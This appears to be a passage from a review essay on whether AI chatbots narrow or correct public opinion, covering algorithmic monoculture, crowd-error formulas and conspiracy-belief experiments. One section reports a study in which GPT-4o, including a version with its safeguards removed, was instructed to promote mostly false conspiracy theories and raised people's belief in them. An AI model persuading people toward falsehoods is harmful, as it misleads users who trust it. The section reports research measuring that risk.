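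Burtch then measured the distance between programs in the same contest, using TF-IDF for wording and an embedding for the method each program used. Wording grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but method did not change significantly. This alone is weak evidence that methods stayed varied, because the margin of error for method includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs differ, is stronger evidence. It fell for wording, and the margin of error for method excludes a similar fall. Still, in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, methods were slightly more alike too.

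Burtch's explanation is that people delegate the choices they don't care about and make the others themselves. Applied to politics, this suggests that someone who asks a chatbot for help arguing against a tax keeps their position and delegates the reasons, while someone who asks whether the tax is a good idea delegates the position too. Kaggle also rewards contestants for trying something different, which political conversation seldom does.

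*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries of a discussion improved the quality of users' comments but made the comments more similar to the summaries. People also engaged less with the discussions. This is evidence that people converged in how they argue, but not that they converged in what they want.

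AI agents can also make what people say more varied. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that simulated discussions among AI agents were less varied than human ones. Yet when AI agents joined people's casual conversations, the average similarity of the human posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. People on their own kept to common themes such as football, but they talked more about games, films and other holidays when AI agents were present. Narrow model output therefore does not by itself show that users' ideas are narrowing.

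### How much agreement to expect

Calling people or models too similar requires a baseline for how similar they should be. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much this judgment depends on the baseline chosen. They check whether different models make the same errors in order to study algorithmic monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same or very similar models.

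If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the others right. The models are then both right or both wrong on 76% of the questions. The extra 8 points look like monoculture when compared with the 68% baseline, but they come entirely from the difference in difficulty between questions.

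Jo and colleagues corrected for question difficulty in data on 72 models and more than 14,000 questions. The correction greatly reduced the correlation between models' errors, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

The result also depends on which models are included. When the analysis covered only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed almost unrelated. The correlation appeared once other companies' models were added, because the analysis has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own errors. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard, which makes monoculture harder to detect the more complete it is.

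Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify their baseline and their choice of models, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigate any disagreement between the results. The same advice applies to studies of people. A study of only ChatGPT users can't show whether they agree because of ChatGPT or because the evidence is clear, so it also needs users of other chatbots and people who use none. The historical baseline matters too, since chatbot users might seem varied compared with the audience of three television networks but uniform compared with social media users in 2020.

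### Why a better shared source can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it doesn't fail and is more accurate than the alternatives. People usually worry instead that it will fail everyone at once.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is identical for both firms. The firm that hires second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

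In a made-up example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking is correct 50% of the time and the algorithm's is correct 53% of the time. Otherwise, each ranking is random. The table gives the average worth of the person each firm hires.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.47 | 6.31 |
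| Both use the algorithm | 6.33 | 6.33 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, both do worse than if neither had.

The cause is the loss of an independent second opinion. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the same list. If it uses a separate ranking, it gets its own first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that person. This gives the pair another chance to find the best candidate when the first firm has overlooked them. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor's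 ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54% of the time. More generally, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

### The reply to the critics of monoculture

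Five years later, Raghavan co-wrote a defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to monoculture, mostly in the context of hiring.

The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whether or not firms share an algorithm. Someone the first firm passes over may also be the next firm's top remaining choice. The second objection concerns people's control over their own prospects, and they find arguments on both sides. A single standard may be easier to game, for example, but separate standards favour people who can afford to send out many applications.

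Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection, about information, more seriously. Several independent algorithms together draw on more evidence than one algorithm of the same quality. But a company could combine the independent algorithms into one, called an ensemble, and in their simulations firms sharing an ensemble made the best hires. Firms using separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building an ensemble may not be practical.

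A language model is a little like an ensemble because it learns from millions of people's writing. The comparison is imperfect because post-training removes some of the variety the model learned, and because its training depends on people continuing to produce independent ideas.

The informational objection also includes a worry about exploration, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, and everyone picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. If they are divided into groups that don't share information, each group has its own chance of discovering the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misidentify the better option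 than people divided into such groups.

This matters more for beliefs than for hiring. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even with a shared ranking some firms have to try lower-ranked candidates. Nothing similar prevents a whole population from adopting one opinion and never testing another. But Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that a few people who ignore the recommendation, or enough differences in taste, can provide all the exploration a population needs. A pull toward the chatbot's opinions is therefore much less dangerous if some people stay anchored to their own views.

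### The error of a crowd and the errors of its members

When a question has a right answer, T, a researcher can calculate what a loss of variety does to accuracy. The formula for the average squared distance to M works for any point on the scale. With T in place of M, the members' average squared error equals the variance plus the squared error of the average opinion. Rearranging gives:

crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − variance

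*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) calls this Page's diversity prediction theorem. The "crowd's error" is the error of the average opinion.

Suppose the true value is 6, half of a population believes it is 2, the other half believes it is 8, and a chatbot that answers 7 moves everyone's belief toward 7.

| Pull toward 7 | Opinions | Average opinion | Crowd's squared error | Members' average squared error | Variance |
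|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 and 7.8 | 5.4 | 0.36 | 6.12 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 4.5 and 7.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A weak pull toward the chatbot's opinion makes both the crowd's average and its members more accurate. At a pull of 50%, the crowd's average is exactly right. A stronger pull moves it past the truth, and when everyone has adopted the chatbot's opinion, it is as wrong as it was at the start, even though the members' average squared error has fallen from 10 to 1.

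Whether full convergence does harm here depends on who acts on the belief. If each member is deciding whether to take a medicine, the members' individual errors matter, and convergence leaves them far better off. If a committee will act on the average of everyone's estimates, the error in that average matters, and the committee gains nothing from convergence.

The members' average error can fall even as the crowd's error rises. If the chatbot's position were 4 instead of 7, a 20% pull would move people to 2.4 and 7.2. The members' average squared error would fall from 10 to 7.2, but the crowd's squared error would rise from 1 to 1.44. A study that tested only whether individual users became more accurate would miss the crowd's loss of accuracy.

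*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the formula guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is never greater than its members' average squared error. People often misread it as proof that more variety makes a crowd more accurate. If the people at 2 and 8 moved to 0 and 10, the variance would rise from 9 to 25, but the members' average squared error would rise from 10 to 26, so the crowd would still be off by 1. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same criticism, with an example in which variety more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

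The formula for changes is safer to use. As *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) shows, the change in the members' average squared error equals the change in the crowd's squared error plus the change in variance. With the 20% pull toward 7, the members' average squared error falls by 3.88, of which 0.64 comes from a more accurate average and 3.24 from lower variance.

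Over many questions, the danger is that people make the same mistakes. If everyone's errors are equally large and average out to zero across questions, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of independent people = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 estimates is about as accurate as the average of 10 independent ones. A shared chatbot could raise that correlation while making each person more accurate, so researchers should report both the correlation and individual accuracy.

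### When convergence is correction

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide the clearest evidence that moving toward a chatbot's answer can be an improvement. In *Just the Facts*, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that researchers had told to argue against it. In the second of two experiments, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something unrelated. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

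Most of the effect seems to have come from evidence, and people appear to have been learning more than deferring to the AI. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade people without facts or reasoning. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and the conversations also lowered confidence among people who distrusted AI.

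Opinions became more spread out in that experiment, with the standard deviation rising from 15.6 to 24.6. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or above could take part, so their ratings began close together, and then some people changed their minds far more than others. Moving toward the right answer can therefore increase variety, at least for a while.

When nobody has a full answer yet, doubt is the right response, and a chatbot that drew everyone toward a confident answer would be spreading an error. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested chatbots within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Confidence in people's own theories fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman,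 the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories and more on urging caution. The conversations didn't measurably increase trust in the official account of that attack.

Chatbots can pull people toward falsehoods almost as well as they can pull them away. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for it or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

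| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

With the first two models, the effects of promoting a conspiracy theory and arguing against it didn't differ in strength by a statistically significant amount. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotional effect by about two thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. In the first two experiments, a later conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the promotional effect.

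Researchers can't tell from the size of a shift in beliefs, or from users' satisfaction, whether convergence has corrected users' mistakes. They have to check the model's position against evidence that doesn't come from the model.

### When there is no right answer to converge on

The crowd-error formula needs a value for T, and there is no agreed value for a question like how much a society should sacrifice today for people who will live in a century. A researcher can measure the spread of opinions on that question and their distance to M, but can't call either an error.

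Most political questions mix facts and values. Whether people support a carbon tax depends partly on how much they think it would cut emissions and partly on how much they value those cuts. A study can ask about the two separately. If a conversation with a chatbot brings people's estimates of the cuts closer to the best available figure and their support for the tax also rises, they may have learned something relevant. If support rises but their factual beliefs stay the same, the chatbot may have shifted their values. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people may have learned a fact that the survey didn't ask about.

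Some questions that sound factual also contain a value judgement. In "What is the best solution to climate change?", "best" could mean cheapest, fastest or fairest. The assistants that Peter and colleagues tested tended to propose technological solutions. Every statement in such an answer could be accurate, but the choice of what to include could still favour one view of what matters.

### For and against convergence on expert opinion

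Dan Williams expects chatbots to draw people toward expert opinion. One reason to let them is that nobody has time to study every issue. On questions such as whether a vaccine is safe, experts are right far more often than people who guess, and wrong beliefs can be deadly. Some variety is just error, and losing it does little harm. Agreement on facts may also improve arguments about values, since people who accept the same estimate of a tax's effects can argue about whether the tax is worth it. Peter and colleagues criticize narrowing, but they agree that variety for its own sake shouldn't be the goal, because maximizing it could bring back harmful or toxic content.

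One objection to convergence on expert opinion is that the experts may be wrong. If everyone has adopted their view, fewer people are left to notice the mistake or try something else, which is the exploration problem again. A chatbot's position may also differ from what experts think, and experts have no special authority over values. Finally, Peter and colleagues argue that when a few language models distribute most knowledge, a few institutions, often private companies, gain influence over which issues the public thinks about. They add that any attempt to preserve "valuable" topics raises the question of who decides what is valuable.

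Convergence on a chatbot's answer is easiest to defend when the evidence is strong, people act on their own beliefs, and someone has checked the answer independently. It is hardest to defend on questions of value and on open scientific questions, where progress depends on some people pursuing ideas that currently look unlikely. On factual questions, moving people only part of the way toward the chatbot's answer is often a reasonable compromise, because it can correct large errors while leaving some disagreement.

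Researchers can test whether a chatbot's users became more accurate, and whether their errors became more correlated, by asking them for forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. They can also count the reasons people give and record which ones disappear. But they can't calculate how many reasons a society needs, or whether 7 is a better position than 3 on a question of value. If the effective number of reasons falls from 4 to 2.6, someone has to read the lost reasons to know whether, for example, people have stopped believing that vaccines contain microchips or stopped noticing what a carbon tax costs rural drivers.
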